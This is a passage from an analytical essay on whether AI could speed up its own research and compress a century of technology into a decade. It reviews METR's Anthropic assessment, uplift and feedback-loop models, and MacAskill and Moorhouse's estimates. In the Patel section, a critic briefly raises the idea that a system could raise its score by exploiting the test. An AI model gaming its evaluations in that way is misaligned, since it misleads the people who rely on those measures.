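must be finite, where T₁ is the length of the first round, T₂ the second, and so on. Ord calls this the Zeno condition. If the first round took 12 weeks and every later round took half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds would fit into 24 weeks. Shrinking towards zero isn't enough by itself. If the second round took half as long as the first, the third a third as long and the fourth a quarter as long, the sum would grow without limit.

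The only other condition is that *A* must eventually pass every finite level, which it can do even with small, shrinking gains. Ord uses two extreme cases to show that a vertical asymptote depends almost entirely on how fast the rounds shorten, and very little on the size of the gains. In the first, each round multiplies *A* by 2^*A*, but the *n*th round takes 1/*n* units of time, and *A* never becomes infinite. In the second, the *n*th round adds only 1/*n* to *A* but takes 1/*n*^1.01 units of time, and *A* becomes infinite at a finite date.

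### How the fast period ends

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times, meaning the time each loop of improvement takes, can come arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can already rewrite the software that connects it to its tools in seconds, but repeating this without changing the underlying model would probably stop helping quite soon. Improving pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades.

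Suppose that the rounds shorten from 12 weeks to six, three and one and a half, and then can't go below one week. If each round improves *A* by the same percentage, growth is faster than exponential for about five months. After that it is exponential, at twelve times the original rate. In this example, the maximum speed-up is the length of the first round divided by the length of the shortest possible round. Rounds that now take three months would have to shrink to about nine days for a tenfold speed-up and to less than a day for a hundredfold speed-up, unless each round also delivered larger gains.

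Ord finds the following sequence plausible:

1. People do the research, and *A* grows exponentially.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum, and growth settles into a new, much faster exponential.
4. *A* nears a ceiling, and growth fades.

An intelligence explosion could continue until it reaches the physical limits of intelligence, but it could also stop well below them. Even the best possible neural network may be far worse than the best possible algorithm, and silicon chips may be far worse than the best possible computer. Training data might lack what a system needs to learn certain skills, or the first AI might have a flaw that its successors can't get rid of. Two explosions could therefore end at different levels of intelligence.

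The sequence also makes early measurements difficult to interpret. If monthly growth in AI capability rose from 10% to 20% and then 30%, and kept rising by ten percentage points a month, capability would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with *t* in months, and remain finite at every date. An observer who saw only the first three figures might conclude that a vertical asymptote was near. A few months of data on returns can't show whether an explosion is under way without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, so Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times.

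### How long would a speed-up need to last?

The compressed decade doesn't require growth to become infinite, as it would at a vertical asymptote. Ord notes that AI research running steadily at ten times its old speed would produce a decade of human-only progress every year and bring many of the same dangers. Arguments against infinite growth therefore don't rule out a tenfold or hundredfold speed-up. The practical question is how fast progress would become and how long it would stay that fast.

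A tenfold speed-up in software progress would speed up AI progress by less than tenfold if compute growth stayed the same, because AI systems also improve when developers train them with more compute. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and a common estimate is that software improves threefold a year. Together, they multiply effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better software, by about 13 a year. With software progress ten times faster, effective compute would grow about as much in one year as it now does in five.

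Physical limits would also cap how long the pace could last. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill suggest that effective compute could grow by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching those limits. At the recent rate, that is about 18 to 27 years' worth of AI progress. A tenfold speed-up would get through it in two or three years, and a hundredfold speed-up in two or three months. If these rough figures are right, AI itself could not advance by a century's worth of progress at the recent rate. But it could still advance by a decade's worth in one year, and very capable AI could keep producing other technologies after its own improvement had slowed.

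### Naam's case against a runaway loop

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) argues that even fully automated AI research probably wouldn't lead to runaway progress. He accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI, and he expects it to advance faster than nearly any other technology. But he estimates from what he considers the best current data that this feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

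The strongest argument that the acceleration could slow or stop is that progress is becoming more expensive. AI companies have kept up their pace by spending exponentially more on compute and staff. If spending can't keep rising at that rate, automated researchers may have to make up the difference before they can accelerate progress. Each gain in capability may also produce a smaller speed-up than the one before. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) describes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that supports part of this argument. They found that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of it has also become more expensive.

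Naam also thinks benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real research, where it still handles only short pieces of the work. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), he doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel would bring dramatic gains. If he is right, then even with an estimate of 20 million automated researchers, we still know little about how much research they would do.

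It is fairly clear that the loop is too weak to sustain itself, but less certain how far it falls short. Naam's chart of the loop's strength links to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose own rough calculation gives a much smaller gap than his. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI benchmarks. In their calculation, the loop sustains itself only if a one-point rise in the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on engineers' reports, they put the actual figure at around 9% since coding agents appeared, and rising, so the loop would need to be about 1.7 times stronger.

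A second method in the same paper can produce a gap as large as Naam's. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems by a number between 0.15 and 0.3, which measures the value of better AI relative to more copies of the same AI. If the share were 10%, a one-point rise would add only 1.5% to 3% to research productivity, five to ten times less than the loop needs to sustain itself. There are no public figures for the share, and it is probably changing fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Even if the share reached 100%, a one-point rise would add 15% to 30%, so at the low end the loop would only just sustain itself. That supports Naam's doubts about full automation, though the range of 0.15 to 0.3 comes from combining two older studies of different tasks.

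His claim that there is no sign of acceleration has held up less well. In November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR concluded that Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks was about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed most of the speedup to AI.

### Patel's replies

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI already excels. An OpenAI system had recently solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. Current systems still show little ability to invent new fields or ask deep questions. Patel thinks this weakness matters less in AI research because AI companies mainly want a training method that works, whereas mathematicians want to understand. A persistent search through many plausible ideas would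 therefore be very valuable to these companies. One researcher told him that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier from existing ideas.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answered his critics, including a reader who uses AI every day at work and saw nothing like the progress Patel described. Patel agreed that AI systems are still worse than people at almost everything. But he pointed out that GPT-6 is much better than GPT-3 at basically everything, even though it can't replace his video editor. AI that was unusually good at AI research could therefore produce successors that were better at everything, even if it had few other skills itself.

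A second critic, Cindy Wu, argued that the hard part is choosing what to measure. A system that improves its score may only have learned to exploit the test, and turning a vague goal into a reliable measure is much of the work of building general AI. Patel replied that good measures already exist. Developers can test how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether it can work out general relativity from texts written before 1700. He added that improvements in learning methods for one task tend to help with others. For example, researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also works for images.

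Patel cited a study he had funded, in which Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more of it artificially. Machine-learning researchers do that work without expertise in other fields, so AI could plausibly take it over, and the finding need not hurt Patel's case. This reasoning applies less to fields such as biology, where new data has to come from the physical world.

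These replies answer the claim that AI can't do research because research is too vague, but they deal less well with the computation needed to check an idea. A computer can verify a formal proof with little computation, but confirming that a new training method works at the largest scale may take an enormous training run. Patel's comparison with mathematics therefore holds only if small experiments are a reliable guide to large ones, which Whitfill and Wu couldn't determine from their data. It is also unclear how far gains on checkable tasks will carry over to work like video editing. The transformer and later reasoning methods did spread widely, but GPT-6 still can't do a video editor's job, even though it can solve a Millennium Prize problem.

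Naam's main objection also still holds, because it concerns how much progress research produces. If *r* were below 1, progress would fade after an initial jump even if AI matched the best human researchers at every task. But Naam's estimate can't rule out an explosion, because it describes a loop in which people still do much of the work, and the measured strength of that loop has been rising.

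## Is AI research already speeding up?

AI research is probably already speeding up, at least at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR unusually wide access to internal data. Most METR staff on the project judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

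A doubling is far short of the tenfold speed-up needed to fit a century of progress into a decade, and it concerns AI rather than technology as a whole. But if AI caused the doubling, then AI is already speeding up its own development by a measurable amount.

### METR's evidence

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The project required the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

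The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, the last year brought roughly two years of progress at the earlier pace.

The interval understates the uncertainty, because the result also depends on how METR analyses the scores. Other reasonable methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case 1.9 would probably be too high, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's staff would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

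In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the possibility that its progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and otherwise kept its old pace. Public models alone could support that reading. Including the unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. Mowshowitz also notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Several forecasters have since brought their dates forward.

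### Did AI cause the acceleration?

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Its staff are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. They think other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the pace first rose.

Progress can also accelerate for reasons that have little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI examined four measures of AI capability and found that three had sped up compared with a steady trend since 2023. The apparent cause was reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Two straight lines fitted those three measures best, so the pace seems to have risen once and then stayed roughly constant. Reasoning models are a poor explanation for METR's result, because the first came out in September 2024, before most of METR's baseline period. But another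 improvement of the same kind could have raised the pace after October 2025.

Outsiders can't check how METR ruled this out. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the redacted material includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the unredacted version. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind another finding, that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

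The redactions therefore weaken some conclusions more than others. Readers can compare the doubled pace with scores for public models, but they have to rely on METR's judgement about the cause and the lack of bottlenecks. They have good reason to trust it, since METR was free to say when a finding depended on redacted information. But METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing all of it might not settle the question.

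### The August risk report

Anthropic said in an August assessment that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company merged into its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It also said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two.

METR read the private version of the same report, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it was more likely too high than too low. But the private version also included the statement that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

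The difference matters because a doubling is a formal threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links its safety measures to the abilities of its models. According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation must be a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

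In April, Anthropic described the acceleration as "well short of" a sustained doubling. In early November, it said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed it.

### How much of the work AI does

AI companies also publish figures on how much work they give to AI, and Anthropic's have risen much faster than METR's estimate of progress.

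| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's approved code that AI wrote | Low single digits, January 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Code merged per Anthropic contributor per day, compared with 2021–2024 | 2.5 times, late 2025 | 8 times, spring 2026 |
| Share of Anthropic's R&D work that AI completed with only high-level supervision | 1%, March 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |

Chan and colleagues cite the figures for approved code and lightly supervised work. Agents still need help with longer tasks. At OpenAI, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*.

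OpenAI also told Fortune (2026) that the number of experiments per researcher had reached a record in August, and that people still set the research priorities. But the company's compute had also grown substantially, so agents may not account for all of the increase in experiments.

There is also some evidence that AI's research judgement is improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions made during AI research, in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. That is a real improvement, but choosing well at one point in a project is easier than deciding which project is worth a year's work.

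### Why eight times the code isn't eight times the progress

Coding is only part of a researcher's job. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to be to produce eight times as much code. The simplest version of his model is

*U* = *M*^*β*

where *M* is the increase in code, *β* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, and *U* is the researcher uplift. An uplift of 2 means that AI is as useful as making researchers twice as fast at everything they do. (This *β* has nothing to do with the one that measured how quickly ideas get harder to find.) If researchers used to spend half their time coding, eight times as much code gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8.

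The estimated uplift changes little with how well code can substitute for the rest of the job. If extra code is of little use without more thinking and planning, researchers would spend less time coding and put the time saved into other work. An eightfold increase in code would then mean that AI had made each hour of coding more than twenty times as productive, and the uplift would be about 2.75. If code can instead replace much of the other work, researchers would code almost all day. AI would then need to make each hour of coding only about four times as productive to produce the same increase in code, and the uplift would be about 3.1.

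The quality of the code matters more. AI may help most with unimportant code, which would reduce the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. It may also write longer code for the same purpose. In a METR trial from early 2025, software developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. Adjusting for both effects brings the uplift down to about 2. Researchers also do work they would never have bothered with before. Kwa's examples include building a web interface for watching long agent runs and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. His central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, but his colleague Nate Rush thinks the real increase in code may be closer to 2.5-fold than eightfold.

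Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments. Kwa uses a formula from Greenblatt in which research speed is proportional to researcher uplift to the power of 0.55 multiplied by compute to the power of 0.45. If compute stays the same, an uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast.

Even that overstates the effect on AI progress as a whole, which also depends on training compute. The last column of this table assumes that only software progress speeds up and uses the growth rates given earlier (threefold a year for software and about 4.5-fold for training compute).

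| Real increase in code | Researcher uplift | Speed of software progress | Speed of AI progress overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |

These figures cover only AI's help with coding in the spring of 2026, and they are well below METR's estimate for the autumn. Newer models and help with other research tasks could explain the gap, but AI may also have caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

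Cotra calculates in the opposite direction. If overall progress has doubled and compute growth hasn't changed, software must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. She assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so the labour uplift has to be the square of that, or about four to nine. Because ideas also get harder to find as progress speeds up, she thinks the uplift might need to be around ten after several months of faster progress. That would be as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day in the outside world, which is different from giving each researcher nine colleagues, who would have to divide the work and coordinate.

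Anthropic's staff have informally reported an uplift of about twelve, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her estimate. This is weak support for her estimate, because people judge their own productivity badly. In the 2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those developers were new to the tools, unlike Anthropic's staff. But METR (2026), which reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, also found that a staff survey gave little evidence about risk, and criticised its sample size and the wording and framing of its questions.

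### When does acceleration sustain itself?

A doubled pace doesn't show that the pace will keep rising. Cunningham and colleagues ask the stricter question of whether better AI would keep accelerating progress even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing.

Their answer depends on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. The elasticity they care about is how much faster software improves, in absolute terms, when software is already 1% better. It has two parts:

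total elasticity = *a* + *b* × *c*

where

- *a* is the direct effect of better software on the speed of further improvement. It is low when earlier progress has used up the easy ideas.
- *b* is how much faster software improves when AI is 1% more capable.
- *c* is how much more capable AI becomes when software is 1% better.

Acceleration sustains itself if the total is above 1. If *a* is 0.2, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 1, the total is 0.7. Software that is 1% better then improves only 0.7% faster, so its percentage growth rate falls. If *b* were 1, the total would be 1.2 and the growth rate would rise.

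Nobody has measured *b* directly, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large the effect of better AI on research would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. They assume that software and research inputs have both been growing about threefold a year, which makes the returns to research effort roughly 1. Data on past models suggest that a 1% increase in effective compute adds about 0.065 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each extra point would therefore have to raise research productivity by at least about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so the loop would have sustained itself if switching to 4.8 had made Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

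The comparison figure of 9% comes from a staff survey. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its first coding agent in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive at all. By April 2026, engineers at Anthropic were reporting a fourfold gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the gain is about 9% a point, compounded.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic for basic details, such as what the question was and how long people spent answering it. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% a point. So 9% is probably too high as an average for those fourteen months. Recent models may still have added more than the average, since early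 coding agents were much less useful.

The 15% threshold is uncertain too. If software has been improving tenfold a year, which is one of the same paper's estimates, the threshold falls to about 7% and the loop would already sustain itself at 9%. If software has been improving 2.5-fold a year, the threshold rises to about 18%. Research inputs may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes, because companies now use much more compute to run coding agents, and that would raise the threshold further. "Below the threshold, but getting closer" is a fair reading of the evidence, and Chan and colleagues reach the same conclusion, but an error in a single input could reverse it.

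### A faster pace and a stronger loop

The pace could have doubled, as METR found, even if the loop can't yet sustain itself, because a single large gain in researchers' speed could double the pace for a while before harder problems slowed it again. Conversely, a loop that could barely sustain itself would hardly change the pace at first, so a steady pace wouldn't rule one out.

Anthropic was also adding staff and compute during the doubling. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration holds both fixed, so METR's result can't show that the condition has been met. If METR is right about the cause, its result is evidence that AI already contributes a great deal to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues' calculation addresses what would happen next, but its inputs are much weaker than METR's data.

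Because ideas get harder to find, as Cotra points out, a company can only stay at twice the old pace if its researcher uplift keeps growing. If Anthropic is still progressing at twice the old pace in late 2027, without a faster build-up of compute, that will be better evidence of a strong feedback loop than the original doubling. A pace three or four times the old one would be better evidence still.

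Money could also help progress keep accelerating. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data, and those improve AI further. Cunningham and colleagues' fuller model includes this economic feedback as well as the feedback through software. Together, the two could pass the threshold even if software feedback alone did not. The researchers leave economic feedback out of their calculation, partly because they expect it to be slower.

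### Better at what?

News coverage made METR's finding sound broader than it was. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, but METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks. Lorica points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more complicated work.

This limitation matters less for AI research than for the rest of the economy, because the feedback loop requires only what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities. Broad capabilities would accelerate too only if better algorithms kept improving performance at ordinary work. If each improvement helped less with that work than the one before, AI research could accelerate for years while most other work changed little.

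The economy has shown little sign of a broad acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. The most likely early result of a narrow acceleration is therefore uneven progress, with breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry but slow change in fields where results are hard to check. This pattern could change quickly if a system built to score well on benchmarks developed a way to learn from very few examples, or to keep learning while people use it.

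## Would better AI bring a century of new technology in a decade?

MacAskill and Moorhouse think it probably would, even if AI research never becomes self-accelerating. Their argument requires AI that can do nearly all the thinking that human researchers do, and enough chips to run it on a huge scale. It has four steps:

1. AI research effort is growing far faster than human research effort.
2. AI will probably match the world's human researchers within two decades.
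3. AI research effort will then keep multiplying for another ten years.
4. Even with steep diminishing returns, that much extra effort would produce more than a century of technological progress in those ten years.

They measure AI research effort by asking how many human researchers, working remotely, could contribute as much.

### Growth in research effort

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculated that if two trends from early 2025 continued, companies could run 25 times as many equally capable AI researchers each year as the year before. The price of running a model at a given level of performance was falling about tenfold a year. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and within three years a better model cost about $0.04. Compute for running models was also growing about 2.5-fold a year.

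The paper describes AI effort as growing 600 times faster than human effort, based on yearly growth of 2,400% and 4%. Comparing how often each doubles is more meaningful. AI effort doubles 4.6 times a year and human effort about once every 18 years, so AI effort doubles roughly 80 times as often.

Such fast growth makes little difference while AI contributes little. But if AI did 1% as much research as people, it would do 25% as much a year later and over six times as much the year after that. MacAskill and Moorhouse define parity as the point where AI adds as much as doubling the number of human researchers would. Extra copies help only with tasks that AI can do, so parity depends on the range of AI's skills as well as the number of copies.

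The conservative scenario for the decade after parity assumes that power shortages have stopped training runs from growing and that there is no software feedback loop. Better algorithms still make AI 2.5 times more efficient each year, and the compute available to run it doubles annually. Research effort therefore grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade. The paper gives ten billion-fold in one place, but its growth rates imply ten million-fold. The aggressive scenario includes a feedback loop, and research effort grows 25-fold a year, or about 100 trillion-fold over the decade.

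Most of the trends behind these numbers have since strengthened the argument. The prices that Chan and colleagues cite have been falling at least ninefold a year, sometimes far faster, and Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the stock of AI chips is growing 3.3-fold a year. However, in a later web version of their paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that scaling up pretraining may be bringing smaller gains than before. More of the improvement now comes from training models to reason, and those gains must eventually slow to the pace of compute growth.

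### Turning effort into technology

To convert effort into technology, MacAskill and Moorhouse use the same kind of equation that economists apply to AI software, with numbers for the whole economy:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 / A^2.4

Here *A* is the level of technology, *S* is total research effort and α is a constant. The 0.75 takes the place of λ, so a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about 30 times as fast. The 2.4 takes the place of β, and such a high value means that ideas get harder to find quickly. With effort growing 4% a year, technology grows steadily at

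0.75 × 4% / 2.4 = 1.25% a year

which is the rate they take as ordinary progress.

The returns to research effort, *r*, are 0.75/2.4, or about 0.31. That is far below the threshold of 1, so technology in general wouldn't keep accelerating through its own feedback. Progress would stay fast only as long as research effort kept multiplying. Solving the equation for ten years that begin at parity gives these approximate results:

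| Yearly growth in research effort | Total growth over ten years | Progress in those ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1,000-fold | 100 years |
| 5-fold (conservative scenario) | 10^7-fold | 300 years |
| 25-fold (aggressive scenario) | 10^14-fold | 680 years |
| 100-fold | 10^20-fold | 1,000 years |

A century of technological progress in a decade therefore requires research effort to double every year. In the conservative scenario, new chips alone would provide that growth, even if algorithms stopped improving at parity. MacAskill and Moorhouse's conclusion therefore doesn't depend on a software feedback loop, and it would hold even if they had overestimated the growth of AI effort by a factor of thousands.

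Diminishing returns also make a millennium of progress much harder to reach than a century. Each tenfold increase in effort adds only about fifty years of progress to the decade. To fit in a thousand years of progress at the present rate, effort would have to grow about 100-fold every year for ten years, four times the growth factor in the aggressive scenario. That is 20 orders of magnitude in total, and Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill suggest that effective compute has room to grow by 20 to 30. When MacAskill and Moorhouse say that a century "may well be an understatement", they point to the ideas of the last thousand years, such as calculus and the printing press, which is a less demanding target than a thousand years of progress at the present rate.

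### Can thinking replace experiments?

So far the equation treats research as pure thought, but researchers also need laboratories, materials and people to run the equipment. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse split research effort into cognitive work, *C*, and physical inputs, *P*:

S = C^0.7 × P^0.3

The 0.7 is roughly labour's share of American spending on research and development. If physical inputs didn't grow at all, a century of progress in a decade would require about 30,000 times as much cognitive work, rather than 1,000 times. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for 10,000 times, which is a little low by their own equation. But their conservative scenario provides ten million times as much, which would yield about 180 years of progress even without growth in physical inputs.

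That result depends heavily on multiplying *C* by *P*, which assumes that enough thinking can always make up for a fixed number of laboratories (an elasticity of substitution of 1). If the elasticity were 0.5, with the same shares, even unlimited thinking could raise research effort only 3.3-fold, and the decade would contain about 20 years of progress. We can't tell which value is right from labour's share of spending, because that share shows what research organisations spend on people today, not what they could achieve with a million times as much thought per experiment.

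MacAskill and Moorhouse raise a similar difficulty in another footnote. As the number of AI researchers grows, they might run out of work they can do in parallel and have to wait for experiments that must happen in order. The footnote models this by making the growth rate of technology proportional to the logarithm of effort, so ten million times the effort raises the pace about 13-fold. They concede that "the case no longer seems clear", especially since this version leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The case is weaker still because effort reaches that level only at the end of the decade. The average speed-up over the decade would be about sevenfold, which gives 70 years of progress.

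Once AI reaches parity, the argument depends mostly on this assumption about substitution. Changing the growth of AI effort by a factor of a thousand changes the estimate by about 150 years out of 300, whereas lowering the elasticity from 1 to 0.5 cuts it from 180 years to 20.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give some good reasons to believe that thinking could replace a lot of physical work. If experiments were the scarce input, laboratories could use the equivalent of millions of years of research labour to choose the best ones and analyse the results. AI systems could also reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods would have needed 80 years to produce what AlphaFold did in one.

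AlphaFold also shows the limits. It learned from structures that experimenters had spent decades working out. It mainly predicts a protein's final shape, while laboratory methods can reveal finer details that matter for drugs. Its database of 200 million shapes has saved a huge amount of work at one step of biology, but it has not advanced biology as a whole by 80 years.

### Biology and the compressed 21st century

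In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years of someone developing "powerful AI". He calls this the "compressed 21st century" in a passage that *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024) quotes. As Shimabukuro (2026) notes, the essay allows for the time that animal experiments, hardware design and clinical trials take.

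Amodei's claim covers only one area of science, but it is bolder than MacAskill and Moorhouse's in one respect, because he expects a roughly tenfold speed-up in a field where researchers often have to wait for living things to grow, age or fall ill. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect drug development to speed up less than most fields, and argue that the world could get its century of progress even if medicine did not advance.

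A simple calculation shows how much the waiting matters. Suppose that developing a treatment takes 100 months. AI makes 90% of the process a hundred times faster and doesn't speed up the rest at all. The first 90 months shrink to 0.9, the other ten stay as they are, and the total is 10.9 months. The speed-up is

1 / (0.9/100 + 0.1) ≈ 9.2

If AI made 90% of the work of developing a technology a hundred times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole process would be only about nine times faster. If trials and other waiting took up half of the time and couldn't be shortened, the process could never become more than twice as fast.

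But this calculation covers how long one treatment takes, and the pace of medicine also depends on how many are in development at once. If AI found twenty times as many good candidates and hospitals could test them all in parallel, twenty times as many treatments would eventually arrive each year, even if each still took years to test. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that, for technology in general, a fixed lag of a few years would delay the start of the fast decade but not prevent it.

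Parallel testing has two limits. Trials need patients, doctors and manufactured doses, which AI can't multiply as easily as ideas. And sometimes researchers can't design the next trial until they know the result of the last one. If understanding a disease takes five trials in a row and each lasts three years, the work will take 15 years however many candidates there are to test. A tenfold speed-up in biology is therefore most plausible for problems that researchers can solve by testing many candidates with quick measurements. It is least plausible for ageing and other slow processes, unless researchers find early signs that reliably predict the final result.

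### Factories that build factories

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to bring more laboratories and equipment too, which would ease these limits. Today, building more machines eventually stops being worthwhile because there aren't enough people to operate them. If AI could control robots well enough to replace most manual labour, factories could produce the robots, chips and power plants for more factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the resulting growth an industrial explosion. It would increase how much the world can make rather than produce new inventions, though better technology would speed it up.

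Their rough calculations give doubling times between several months and a few years. High-tech factories take about one to three years to build, though Tesla built one in Shanghai in ten months. If an automated factory could build a copy of itself in two years, and three quarters of the factories were doing so, their number would double about every two and a half years. Robots might repay their cost faster. If a $100,000 robot worked almost around the clock and so did the work of five employees who each earned $50,000 a year, it would pay for itself in under six months.

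Damon Binder makes a more careful estimate in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used US government tables for 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it owns. From these he calculated the fastest the economy could grow if machines did all the work. With 2017 production methods and no new technology, output could double in about a year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included. If the economy reinvested only half of its output, it would double every 20 months.

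These rates apply to an economy that is already automated. Getting there would take longer, because the world has few capable robots and few of the machine tools that make them. In Binder's model, total production first doubles after several years. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. Raw materials are a smaller obstacle than they might seem, since mining accounts for only about 1% of output. However, cheap oil would run out, and switching to solar, batteries and nuclear power would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

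The weakest assumption behind the compressed century is that thinking can substitute for laboratories, but fast physical growth could make that assumption unnecessary. If thinking were a poor substitute, research effort could grow only about as fast as the number of laboratories. If that number doubled every year, though, research effort would double too, which is what a century in a decade requires. The fast decade would then begin after the industrial build-up rather than at parity. It would also depend on robots that can do skilled physical work cheaply, which MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument about research effort doesn't assume.

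Binder argues that production could grow a lot even if some tasks always need people. If people had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. Twenty times as many inspectors can inspect twenty times as many factories, but extra workers don't shorten a wait, so no number of doctors can make a three-year trial finish in a month. Extra workers can partly speed up the supply of specialised materials. A new supply chain may need several stages that each take a year or more to build, but a company with enough money and labour can build some of them at the same time.

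### How fast can organisations change?

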